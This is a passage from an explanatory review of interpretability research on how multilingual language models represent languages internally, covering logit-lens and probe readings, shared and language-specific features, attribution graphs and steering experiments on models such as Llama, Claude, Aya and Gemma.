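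That inference is weaker than it looks because both sets of sentences are in English, so the subtraction removes whatever their states share because of the language and leaves mostly the difference between love and hate. Even if every language uses the same direction for that difference, English sentences may give the cleanest estimate of it because the model was trained on more English than any other language. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they were largely the same, although the researchers traced part of the remaining difference to language. The experiment also used separate vectors to set the topic and the output language, which an interlingua would allow.

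Wu and colleagues tried a similar experiment on sentiment in Llama 3, and its results were less clear. They added the difference between "Good" and "Bad", or between their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They describe the steering across languages as consistently successful, but the effects were small:

| Text | No steering | English vector, towards positive | English vector, towards negative |
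|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.161 |

The scores measure average sentiment, and their standard deviation between runs was at least 0.022, which is larger than any of these four shifts. The vector from the Chinese words did no better. When the researchers used it to make Chinese text more positive, the score fell to 0.153.

### Code, images and sound

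Wu and colleagues have better evidence from inputs that are not in a human language. Their "semantic hub" hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from sight, hearing and other sources. In a language model, the early layers would convert every kind of input into one shared space, the middle layers would compute there, and the last layers would convert the result into output. The words nearest to points in that space would come from the model's dominant language.

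English words appeared in readings from Llama 3 on arithmetic expressions and from Llama 2 on Python code. After a comma in a Python list such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, "and" scored higher in the middle layers than the number that came next, on average over 6,923 commas. "And" is also a Python keyword, but the keywords "or" and "not" scored lower. In function calls, the early and middle layers were mostly closer to the name of an argument, such as "end", than to the expression passed for it.

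For images, the researchers used LLaVA and Chameleon, which process pictures as a sequence of patches alongside text. They showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the nearest token in the vocabulary was the English name of the colour more than 20% of the time. The effect was much weaker with photographs. In Chameleon, the average probability of a noun from the photograph's caption stayed below 0.1%, although in the middle and upper layers it was higher than for nouns from an unrelated caption. In SALMONN, a model that takes sound as input, words that described a recording had a similarly small advantage.

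The interventions had larger effects:

- **Code.** Python's function range can take one argument, the end of a sequence, or two, the start and the end. At 159 places where a program used one argument, the researchers added the unembedding row for "start" minus the row for "end" to Llama 2's state at layer 17. At the best strength, the model wrote the two-argument version in 67% of cases.
- **Images.** They showed Chameleon two colours and replaced the states for one of them with the row for a new colour's English name minus the row for the old one. Asked what the colours were, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases, at the best layer. Because the untouched colour stayed correct, the vector did not simply push the model to say one word.
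- **Sound.** They played SALMONN recordings of animals and asked whether each animal was a mammal. Adding the difference between two animal names shifted the answer in the expected direction.

These experiments are good evidence that the models use the shared space, since a direction taken from English words changed how they handled code and pictures. The experiments do not show that the space contains English words. In the constructed example with "flower" and 花, the English row had a component for the concept and another for English. If two English rows have the same amount of the English component, subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the difference between the concepts. Wu and colleagues subtracted rows in all three experiments, so they would have seen the same results if the space consisted of language-independent features.

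### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues tested up to 12 models on up to 27 languages and asked whether different probing methods assign the same latent language to the same state. Each method gives a distribution *q*, where *q*(ℓ) is the share it assigns to language ℓ.

- **The logit lens.** When the answer was known, the researchers scored each language by Wendler and colleagues' method. For ordinary text they generated short continuations from a middle layer and had a separate program identify their language.
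- **The tuned lens.** They used the same procedure, with corrections that they had trained on text in 27 languages.
- **A Gaussian mixture.** At each layer, they fitted one bell-shaped cloud of points per language to the states from up to 100 prompts in that language. A new state's score for a language is the density of that language's cloud at the state, divided by the sum of the densities of all the clouds. This probe never uses the vocabulary.

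They compared the distributions using three main measures. **Dominance** is the largest share in *q*, so it is high when one language stands out. The **pivot rate** is the proportion of prompts for which the top language differs from the task language. **Agreement** is the proportion of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

Suppose the prompt is Turkish and, using invented numbers, the logit lens gives English 0.5, Turkish 0.3 and French 0.2, while the Gaussian mixture gives Turkish 0.6, French 0.3 and English 0.1. Dominance is 0.5 for the lens and 0.6 for the mixture. The prompt counts as a pivot for the lens but not for the mixture. "Pivot" here only labels the top language, which need not be English, and does not show that any computation passes through that language.

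In translation with known answers, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, a highly multilingual open model. On ordinary exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English even more weight than in the translation task, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture gave most of the weight to the language of the question. The Gaussian mixture differed most from the logit lens in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, between the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way up.

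The models also differed from one another in more than how much English they showed. The scores in the table are the models' accuracy on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, which the researchers used to measure how multilingual each model is.

| Model | INCLUDE score | Gaussian mixture | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 27.7 | Dominance drops near the start and recovers later; pivots to English and to other languages | English stays strong |
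| OLMo-2 (7B) | 33.8 | Dominance high in almost every layer | Moderate rate of confident pivots, consistent with a lean towards English |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 40.1 | Dominance drops near the start and recovers later; a temporary rise in pivots to English | English weaker than in Llama 2 |
| Apertus (8B) | 53.1 | Dominance low until the late layers; pivots almost all to languages other than English | Correct language takes over earlier |

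Bayazit and colleagues interpret low dominance as a sign that languages are mixing, since a state then no longer belongs clearly to one cloud. On this interpretation, Llama 2 and Aya mix languages early and then separate them again, while Apertus keeps them mixed for most of the network. OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, keeps them apart through almost the whole network. Its score for general multilingual ability is between those of Llama 2 and Aya, so that ability does not predict the pattern.

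OLMo-2 and Apertus were the only models in the study whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The researchers examined ten from each, covering about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Here they counted a pivot only if the wrong language had a share of at least 0.6, to exclude cases where it barely led. In OLMo-2, the Gaussian mixture separated the languages clearly from the earliest checkpoint. With the logit lens, a dominant language emerged over the first 20–30% of this period, and confident pivots then slowly became more frequent. In Apertus, the results from both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. The two probes seldom gave the same top language at any stage in either model, and the match was poorest in Apertus.

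Other changes made less difference. The subject of the questions barely affected the shape of the curves. Training a model to follow instructions did not systematically shift it towards English. The researchers had expected such a shift because instruction data are often less multilingual than the original training text.

Bayazit and colleagues say that without ground truth they can document the disagreement but cannot settle which probe, if any, best reflects the computation. They also note that the models they studied are small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that the Gaussian mixture is the only probe of its kind they tried. They made no interventions and left out code, mathematics and languages with very little training text.

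### How one state can have two languages

The logit lens and the Gaussian mixture can disagree because the lens uses only the parts of the state that point along the token rows. The mixture uses any difference between prompts in different languages, including traces of the script or of earlier words that don't affect the next token.

Adding a fourth component to the constructed example can show this. The component records the language of the prompt, and is 3 for Chinese prompts and −3 for English ones. Suppose the cloud for Chinese prompts is centred on (2, 0, 0, 3) and the cloud for English prompts on (2, 0, 0, −3). The mixture then classes a state of (2, 0, 0, 3) as Chinese, because it lies at the centre of the Chinese cloud. The lens still returns "flower" with a probability of 60%, because both token rows have a 0 in the fourth component. OLMo-2 may contain many states like this, which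 would explain why its languages stay in separate regions while the lens still favours English.

With the tuned lens, the reading can become 花. The lens's correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, which in this example is Chinese whenever the last component is 3. It can therefore learn to turn the 3 into a Chinese component of 1, which raises the score of 花 from 2 to 3.

| State (concept, English, Chinese, prompt language) | Logit lens | Gaussian mixture | Tuned lens |
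|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 3), no English | "flower", 60% | Chinese | 花, 65% |
| (2, 1, 0, 3), some English | "flower", 67% | Chinese | 花, 57% |

The second state contains English, but the tuned lens still returns Chinese. The lens could hide a real English pivot in this way, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. Bayazit and colleagues see a sign of the same problem in its strong bias toward the language of the task.

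The Gaussian mixture could also miss a pivot, because the researchers fitted its clouds to the same kinds of states that it classifies. If a model turned every Chinese prompt into English at layer 20, the Chinese cloud at that layer would consist of those English-like states and overlap the English cloud. The probe would then split its score between the two languages instead of assigning it to English. An interlingua would also make the clouds overlap, so low dominance is evidence against separate processing but cannot distinguish a pivot from an interlingua. Since the mixture would give English little extra weight in either case, the lower weight it gives English is not evidence that the logit lens results for English are wrong.

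Another measurement uses neither the vocabulary nor the fitted clouds. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so researchers can compare which ones the model uses for the same text in different languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that the router's choices depend on the language in the early and late layers but are much more similar across languages in the middle layers. The closer a language's middle-layer routing is to that of English, the better the model performs in that language. This link to English cannot be an artifact of the logit lens, because the comparison does not decode any words. But the model need not be translating into English. The sub-networks that English uses may simply be the best trained, and a language that shares them would benefit.

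## Features and circuits shared between languages

The logit lens and the Gaussian mixture each assign a whole hidden state to a language. A feature dictionary instead splits the state into parts, so researchers can look for a part that stays the same when the language changes. They label that part only after finding it.

In the constructed example with "flower" and 花, the logit lens returned "flower" for both (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0). A dictionary with separate entries for the concept, English and Chinese would show that only the second state contains English. In practice, researchers have to learn the entries from the model's activations, and this training can produce the wrong ones.

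### Multilingual features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. A sparse autoencoder approximates a state *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + f₁(*x*) d₁ + f₂(*x*) d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f(*x*) is that feature's activation, which cannot be negative, and *b* is a constant vector. If x̂ is the approximation, training minimises the average of

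‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(*x*) ‖d₁‖ + f₂(*x*) ‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, which pushes most activations to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

Many features responded to the same thing in several languages. The best known is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's summary, it responds to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text.

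*Scaling Monosemanticity* labels features by the passages that activate them most strongly. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Similarly, the passages that activate a feature most strongly could have the same topic in every language, while those that activate it weakly have different topics.

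### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the state at one layer, but not how features at one layer produce features at the next. To follow a whole computation, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons of all the feed-forward networks with features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

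a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ),

where the matrix W_ℓ determines what the features respond to and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then approximates the output y_ℓ of the feed-forward network at layer ℓ by adding up the contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

y_ℓ ≈ D(1→ℓ) a_1 + D(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

The matrices D determine what each feature writes. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and activity.

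For a single prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. They record how the real model distributes its attention and hold that pattern fixed, along with the rescaling steps. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add the difference as an "error node". On that prompt, the corrected system gives exactly the same output as the real model, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

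effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

The total input to *t* is the sum of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "large" in Chinese has a threshold of 4. It receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a general feature for saying "large" and 1 × 2 = 2 from a feature that detects Chinese. The total of 5 exceeds the threshold, but neither input would alone, so the feature becomes active only when the answer should mean "large" and the language is Chinese.

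A full graph can have millions of such connections even for a short prompt. The researchers remove those with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and ended each prompt with an opening quotation mark. This is the question for which the J-lens readings of another Claude model included "big" beside 大. The three graphs had much the same structure:

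1. In the early layers, features at the word "small", *petit* or 小 represent its meaning as a size. In French, the model also has to assemble *contraire* ("opposite") from several tokens before features shared with the other languages respond to it.
2. In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the last position, where the model predicts the answer.
3. These features help to turn smallness into largeness, and features for saying "large" become active.
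4. Meanwhile, other features track the language from cues such as the style of the quotation mark. Together with the features for saying "large", they activate features for the right word in the right language.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled 27 of the features in these graphs as multilingual. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Most of the multilingual features were thus active in all three languages, but the model did not rely on them equally in each.

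An attribution graph describes the corrected transcoder, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the output language in the real model, one at a time.

| Part | Where the features are | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last position | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
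| Operand | Early layers, at the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last position | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The swaps worked in all three languages, but changing the operation required activating the synonym features far more strongly than normal. The researchers set these features to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt. In each language, the answer changed at about four times the activation in that English prompt, so the features had a similar effect in all three. The swap also weakened the later features for saying "large" and left the earlier ones unchanged, as the graph predicts. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the researchers'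 method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted feature changes.

The choice of features mattered for the operand because many features at the word "small" seem to respond to that word alone. The researchers chose the size features because they had the most influence on the answer in the graph. The successful swap shows that those features carry the meaning into the computation, but it doesn't show that the model represents "small" only as a size.

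These results are strong evidence against fully separate processing, because synonym features from an English prompt would not produce a French synonym if French prompts used their own components for antonyms. The results are weaker evidence against an English pivot. The same swap would also work in a model that first converted *petit* into the English word "small", and such a model could still write its answer in any language.

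In the graph, the features for saying "large" raise the scores of both "large" and "big", so they aren't tied to one English word. This suggests that they represent a concept, but they could still represent a group of English synonyms.

### English as the default output

English has a privileged role in the circuit, even though the circuit's central features are shared between languages. The features for saying "large" often act directly on the output and raise the scores of "large" and "big" more than those of the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

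On an English prompt, the features that detect an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. They work mainly by suppressing other features that would push the answer away from English. Their strongest negative connection is to a feature that raises the scores of words for "large" in Romance languages, such as French, and lowers them in other languages, especially English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses multilingual features, with English as the default output.

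This kind of default could explain many of the English readings from the logit lens. The lens leaves out any later features that select French or Chinese, so if a shared feature acts more strongly on "big" than on 大, the lens will rank "big" higher even on a Chinese prompt, as it did with "flower" for the state (2, 0, 0). Lindsey and colleagues found the default in Haiku, not Llama 2, so the explanation for Llama 2 is still an inference.

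### Beyond one question

To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they counted the features that were active anywhere in the two versions and calculated

overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in either).

If a paragraph and its translation each activate 100 features and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compared this overlap with that of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. Names and numbers that stay the same in translation could account for some of the overlap, but English and Chinese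 also shared features, even though they use different scripts.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same circuit in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a learned dictionary. They asked the model for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, a total of 54 prompts. They used AUROC to measure how well each neuron distinguished prompts by language, by the word whose opposite was requested, or by a shared attribute such as temperature. AUROC is the chance that a neuron has a higher value on a random prompt from the right group than on one from outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

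Using cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, they found hundreds of neurons that strongly encoded the language, with a large peak in the final layers, and tens that encoded the word or the attribute. Neurons for the word were in the early and middle layers, and those for the attribute were only in the middle layers. One early neuron responded to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. These results are useful support for Lindsey and colleagues because they come from a different model and cannot be an artifact of dictionary training.

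The replication was only partial. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the antonym relation that was active across all the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself. The model may spread these functions over many neurons. With so few prompts, some neurons may also pass the test by chance. For example, one neuron perfectly separated Hindi prompts from the rest, but its automatically generated description is about names with endings such as "-berg".

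### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammatical categories are a harder case than words for size and temperature, because languages differ in which categories they have and how they mark them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other categories in two models, the mostly English Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B.

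They took sentences in Aya's 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have annotated the grammar of each word. They kept only the grammatical categories annotated in at least six languages. For each category and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's middle layer whether a sentence contains, for example, a plural or a past tense. The probe's input is the sum of that layer's states at all the sentence's tokens.

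The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer of each model, then asked which of its features had the most influence on each probe. The direct way to find out is activation patching, in which they would copy a feature's activation from another run and see how the probe's score changes. Because this takes a separate run for every feature, they used an estimate called attribution patching:

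estimated effect = (slope of the score) × (new activation − old activation).

The slope is how fast the probe's score changes as the feature's activation changes. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation falls from 3 to 1, the estimated effect is −1. Because the slope can change along the way, the researchers calculated it at ten points between the two activations. They kept the 32 most influential features for each category and language.

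The overlap between languages reached 50% by Lindsey and colleagues' measure, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Most features mattered in only a few languages, but most categories had several that mattered in nearly all of the languages. The overlap was generally similar in Llama 3 and Aya, so the sharing did not depend on the model being designed to be multilingual.

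To test how much the probes relied on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed features from the state and measured the probes' performance again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages, a loose definition that would include a feature for French and Spanish alone. Removing all the multilingual features from Llama 3's states lowered average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%. Most of the effect therefore came from features that many languages share, so the loose definition makes little difference to the result.

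On average, two categories shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. The researchers expected this larger overlap because many languages mark the two together, as French does with *il* ("he"). Removing the features for gender can therefore also remove information about number.

The gender results are hard to explain if the model pivots through English words. English marks gender on pronouns such as "he" and "she" but not on most nouns, so a French noun would lose its gender when converted to an English word. A feature that tracks gender in 15 languages seems more like part of an interlingua. The evidence would be stronger if the probes had tested only nouns for things, because many sentences mention people, whose gender English pronouns do express.

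### Changing the grammar of a translation

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so Brinkmann and colleagues changed features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one multilingual feature each for number, gender and tense, choosing those whose activating passages were easiest to interpret. They left out gender for Turkish, which does not mark it.

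While the model wrote its translation, the researchers set the chosen feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had seen in ordinary text. They kept the part of the state that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so that only the feature changed. Changing the tense feature, for example, should turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one. To check the result, they gave the finished translation back to the model without intervening and used the probes to identify its grammatical properties.

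In tests with 64 sentences per setting, changing one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical category, and the other categories usually stayed the same. Because the same feature worked in several languages, this is evidence that the models can use shared grammatical features to generate text, and that these features are not just useful to a classifier.

The edits were unreliable, though. For some categories, editing one feature was often not enough. With more natural sentences, some edits failed or made the model produce nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the edits for each category and language. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the model's writing. This suggests that a model may use partly different features to recognise a plural and to produce one.

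Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the common language inside these models may consist of concepts rather than English words. They add that these concepts are probably biased towards English usage, though their experiments did not test this.

### What the dictionaries can miss

Feature dictionaries leave out part of what the model does. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the model's states unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder in a small 18-layer model without the error corrections, it predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. The original model had answered all of these prompts correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.

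The error nodes make an attribution graph match the model's output, but nobody can interpret what they contain. If rare Chinese constructions ended up mostly in the error nodes, the remaining features would make Chinese processing look more like English processing than it is.

The graphs for "small" also omit a central step. Antonym features help turn smallness into largeness by changing which positions the model attends to, but the method holds attention fixed, so it cannot show how this happens. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The swaps show that antonym features affect the real model's answer, but not how they do so.

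A transcoder may also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common penalties on activity favored this replacement. Under the pivot hypothesis, English is an intermediate step that could be hidden this way. If a model went from *petit* to the English word "small" and then to largeness, a transcoder might connect *petit* directly to largeness and leave out the English word.

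A dictionary's features depend partly on the text used to train it. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. To test it in other languages, they replaced Llama 3's states with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. A score of 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 means the result was as bad as setting the states to zero.

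| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

A dictionary trained on English can also combine a concept and the language into one entry, which makes the concept look specific to English. In the constructed example, suppose that every state in the training text is (2, 1, 0), because the flower concept always occurs with English. With directions of length 1, separate entries for the concept and English would need a total activation of 2 + 1 = 3. A single entry pointing along (2, 1, 0) needs only √5, or about 2.24, so the penalty on activity favours it.

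If that entry's activation is its dot product with the state, the entry also responds to the Chinese state (2, 0, 1) and reconstructs it as (1.6, 0.8, 0). The reconstruction adds an English component that the Chinese state lacks, and the state's Chinese component is left in the error. The entry still looks like a language-independent feature because it is active in both languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares English-only and multilingual sparse autoencoders that differ only in the languages of their training text. The researchers trained both kinds for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each on 2.1 billion tokens from Wikipedia, then used their features to change the language in which the models wrote translations and summaries. In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders gave better control of the language and better text. In Llama, the gains were smaller, and control of the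 language was about as good as with the English-only autoencoders. The researchers argue that English-only autoencoders represent rarer, language-specific features weakly or miss them, which would make a model seem to share more features between languages than it does.

Shared features also appear in dictionaries with balanced training, so this bias cannot be the whole explanation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used transcoders trained on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

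*H* = −(sum over languages of *p* log *p*) / log 5,

where *p* is the share of the feature's active passages in one language. A feature that is active in one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In their 12-layer models and in Llama-3.2-1B, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end.

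The choice of examples also limits how far these findings generalize. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the swaps. This makes it harder to fit the labels to the results, but it does not make the prompts representative.

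Like the Llama 2 study, the experiments on antonyms used words that are easy to translate, so they do not test whether a model inherits the ambiguities of English. Arora and colleagues included Weaver's "fast", but only as the opposite of "slow".

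## Features tied to one language or one script

The middle layers of multilingual models contain features that respond to only one language, or to only one script used to write it, alongside features shared across languages. The antonym circuit in Haiku and the shared grammatical features in Llama 3 and Aya fit a simpler picture, in which the first and last layers deal with a particular language and the middle layers use representations common to all languages.

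### Strings that could be Portuguese or Spanish

*Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week") is a correct sentence in both Portuguese and Spanish. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) used 70 such strings, along with ordinary sentences, to test where Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, represents individual languages. They predicted that different languages would form clear clusters in the first and last layers and overlap more in the middle. They also expected the ambiguous strings to lie between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters in the outer layers and to have weaker ties to either language in the middle layers. Finally, they expected a classifier to identify languages best in the outer layers.

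One study used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. The researchers averaged the model's states over all the tokens in each sentence, then averaged the results for each language to find its centroid. In every layer, at least 96% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centroid. With transcripts of TED talks, the figure was at least 92%.

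They also trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the states at each layer. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that language that are right.

| Layer | F1, all languages | F1, Portuguese | F1, Spanish | Centroid nearest to the ambiguous strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
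| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Portuguese 85%, Spanish 15% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | Portuguese 17%, Spanish 83% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | Portuguese 77%, Spanish 23% |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Portuguese 1%, Spanish 99% |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | French 100% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | Spanish 32%, French 68% |

The overall score fell only slightly after the first layer and was no higher at the end than in the middle. For Portuguese and Spanish, it was higher in the middle layers than in the first, contrary to the prediction.

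Martins and Dunn describe a lean towards Spanish in the ambiguous strings from layer 4 onwards, although most of the strings were nearer to Portuguese in layer 8. The results for the late layers are hard to interpret. In layer 15, every string was nearest to French, even after a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches, which may be a poor reference for short strings adapted from news stories.

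The researchers also measured how far a preceding sentence moved the state of an ambiguous string. Portuguese sentences moved it more than Spanish ones, which fits the state having started nearer to Spanish. The movement was smallest in the first and last layers, which the researchers take as a sign that those layers contain more information about language. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that the string's tokens have had only one attention step to take in information from the preceding sentence.

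Martins and Dunn conclude that information about language is present throughout the model, and that layers differ only in how strongly they express it. They accept that the middle layers may also contain shared concepts, but say that language, rather than content, is the main factor organizing the states. The centroid test can't show that language matters more than content. All three centroids average the same sentences, so the content of any one sentence puts it at about the same distance from each of them.

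Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence's content puts its state 10 units from the average, and that Portuguese and Spanish differ by 1 unit in a direction at right angles to the content. A Portuguese sentence is then 10 units from the Portuguese centroid and √101, or about 10.05, units from the Spanish one. Every sentence is nearest to the centroid of its own language. Yet the Portuguese sentence is only 1 unit from its Spanish translation, and about 14 units from an unrelated Portuguese sentence whose content lies at right angles to its own. The test would show three perfect language clusters even though the model's states are organized almost entirely by meaning.

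The real difference between languages is probably larger than in this example, because the distances to a sentence's own centroid were typically more than one standard deviation below average. But averaging over tokens also exaggerates this difference, because all the tokens in a sentence share a language, while their separate meanings partly cancel out.

Under all three hypotheses, the middle layers must retain some information about language, because the last layers need it to produce an answer in the right language.

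*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models between languages, reports that simple classifiers identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average states for different languages differed most in direction later, in layers 22 to 32, and most language-specific neurons were in layers 24 to 28. A classifier can be accurate even when the difference between languages is small, as long as it is consistent, so high accuracy in the middle layers is compatible with a language signal that grows towards the end.

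### Features for a single language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, identified some of the features that carry this information. They took existing sparse autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 100 sentences through each model in ten languages. For each feature and language they calculated

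ν = (average activation in that language) − (average activation in the other nine).

A language-independent feature would score near zero for every language. For most languages, one feature in each layer scored far above the rest.

These features seem to track the language of the passage as well as that of the word. When a Spanish sentence ended in a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the French or Korean feature was less active. The changes were greater in deeper layers, and greater for French nouns than for Korean ones.

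To test whether the model uses them, Deng and colleagues removed each language's top two features while the model processed text. If *d* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the state *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *d*) *d*,

which leaves nothing along *d* and keeps everything at right angles to it. They then measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Removing a language's features affected text in that language much more than text in the others, though the size of the effect varied widely between layers.

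Removing the French features hardly changed the loss on Japanese in any layer. It changed the loss on Spanish considerably in some layers, partly because the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish in six layers. In some layers, removing both features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. Either feature alone may be enough to mark the text as French, in which case the model would lose that information only when both are removed.

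These results are good evidence that the model depends on features for particular languages and that many of its other abilities do not depend on them. But Deng and colleagues excluded English because it often behaves differently from other languages in these models, so the results do not cover English-only features. Removing those features would be the most informative test of the pivot hypothesis.

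### One language in two scripts

A feature that responds only to Hindi might be detecting the language or just the Devanagari script in which it is usually written. Bayazit and colleagues warn that methods that infer a language from the geometry of hidden states can confuse it with script, tokenization or subject matter. The classifier for 200 languages shows signs of this problem: it was almost perfect on Thai, the only language in its data with Thai script, but scored only about 0.76 on Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari.

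Changing the script while keeping the words the same can test whether a feature is tied to a language or to its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite text from nine languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Korean, in Latin letters. They studied two Llama 3 and two Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they selected the neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that were active mainly in one or a few languages. They then repeated the selection with the rewritten text and measured the overlap between the two sets in the same way as Lindsey and colleagues.

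The overlap was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 across languages in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which keeps the script but destroys the grammar, left an overlap of about 0.60. The units for rewritten text also differed from the English ones, even though both texts used Latin letters. Verma and colleagues conclude that models organize languages around their written form and lack a fully unified interlingua.

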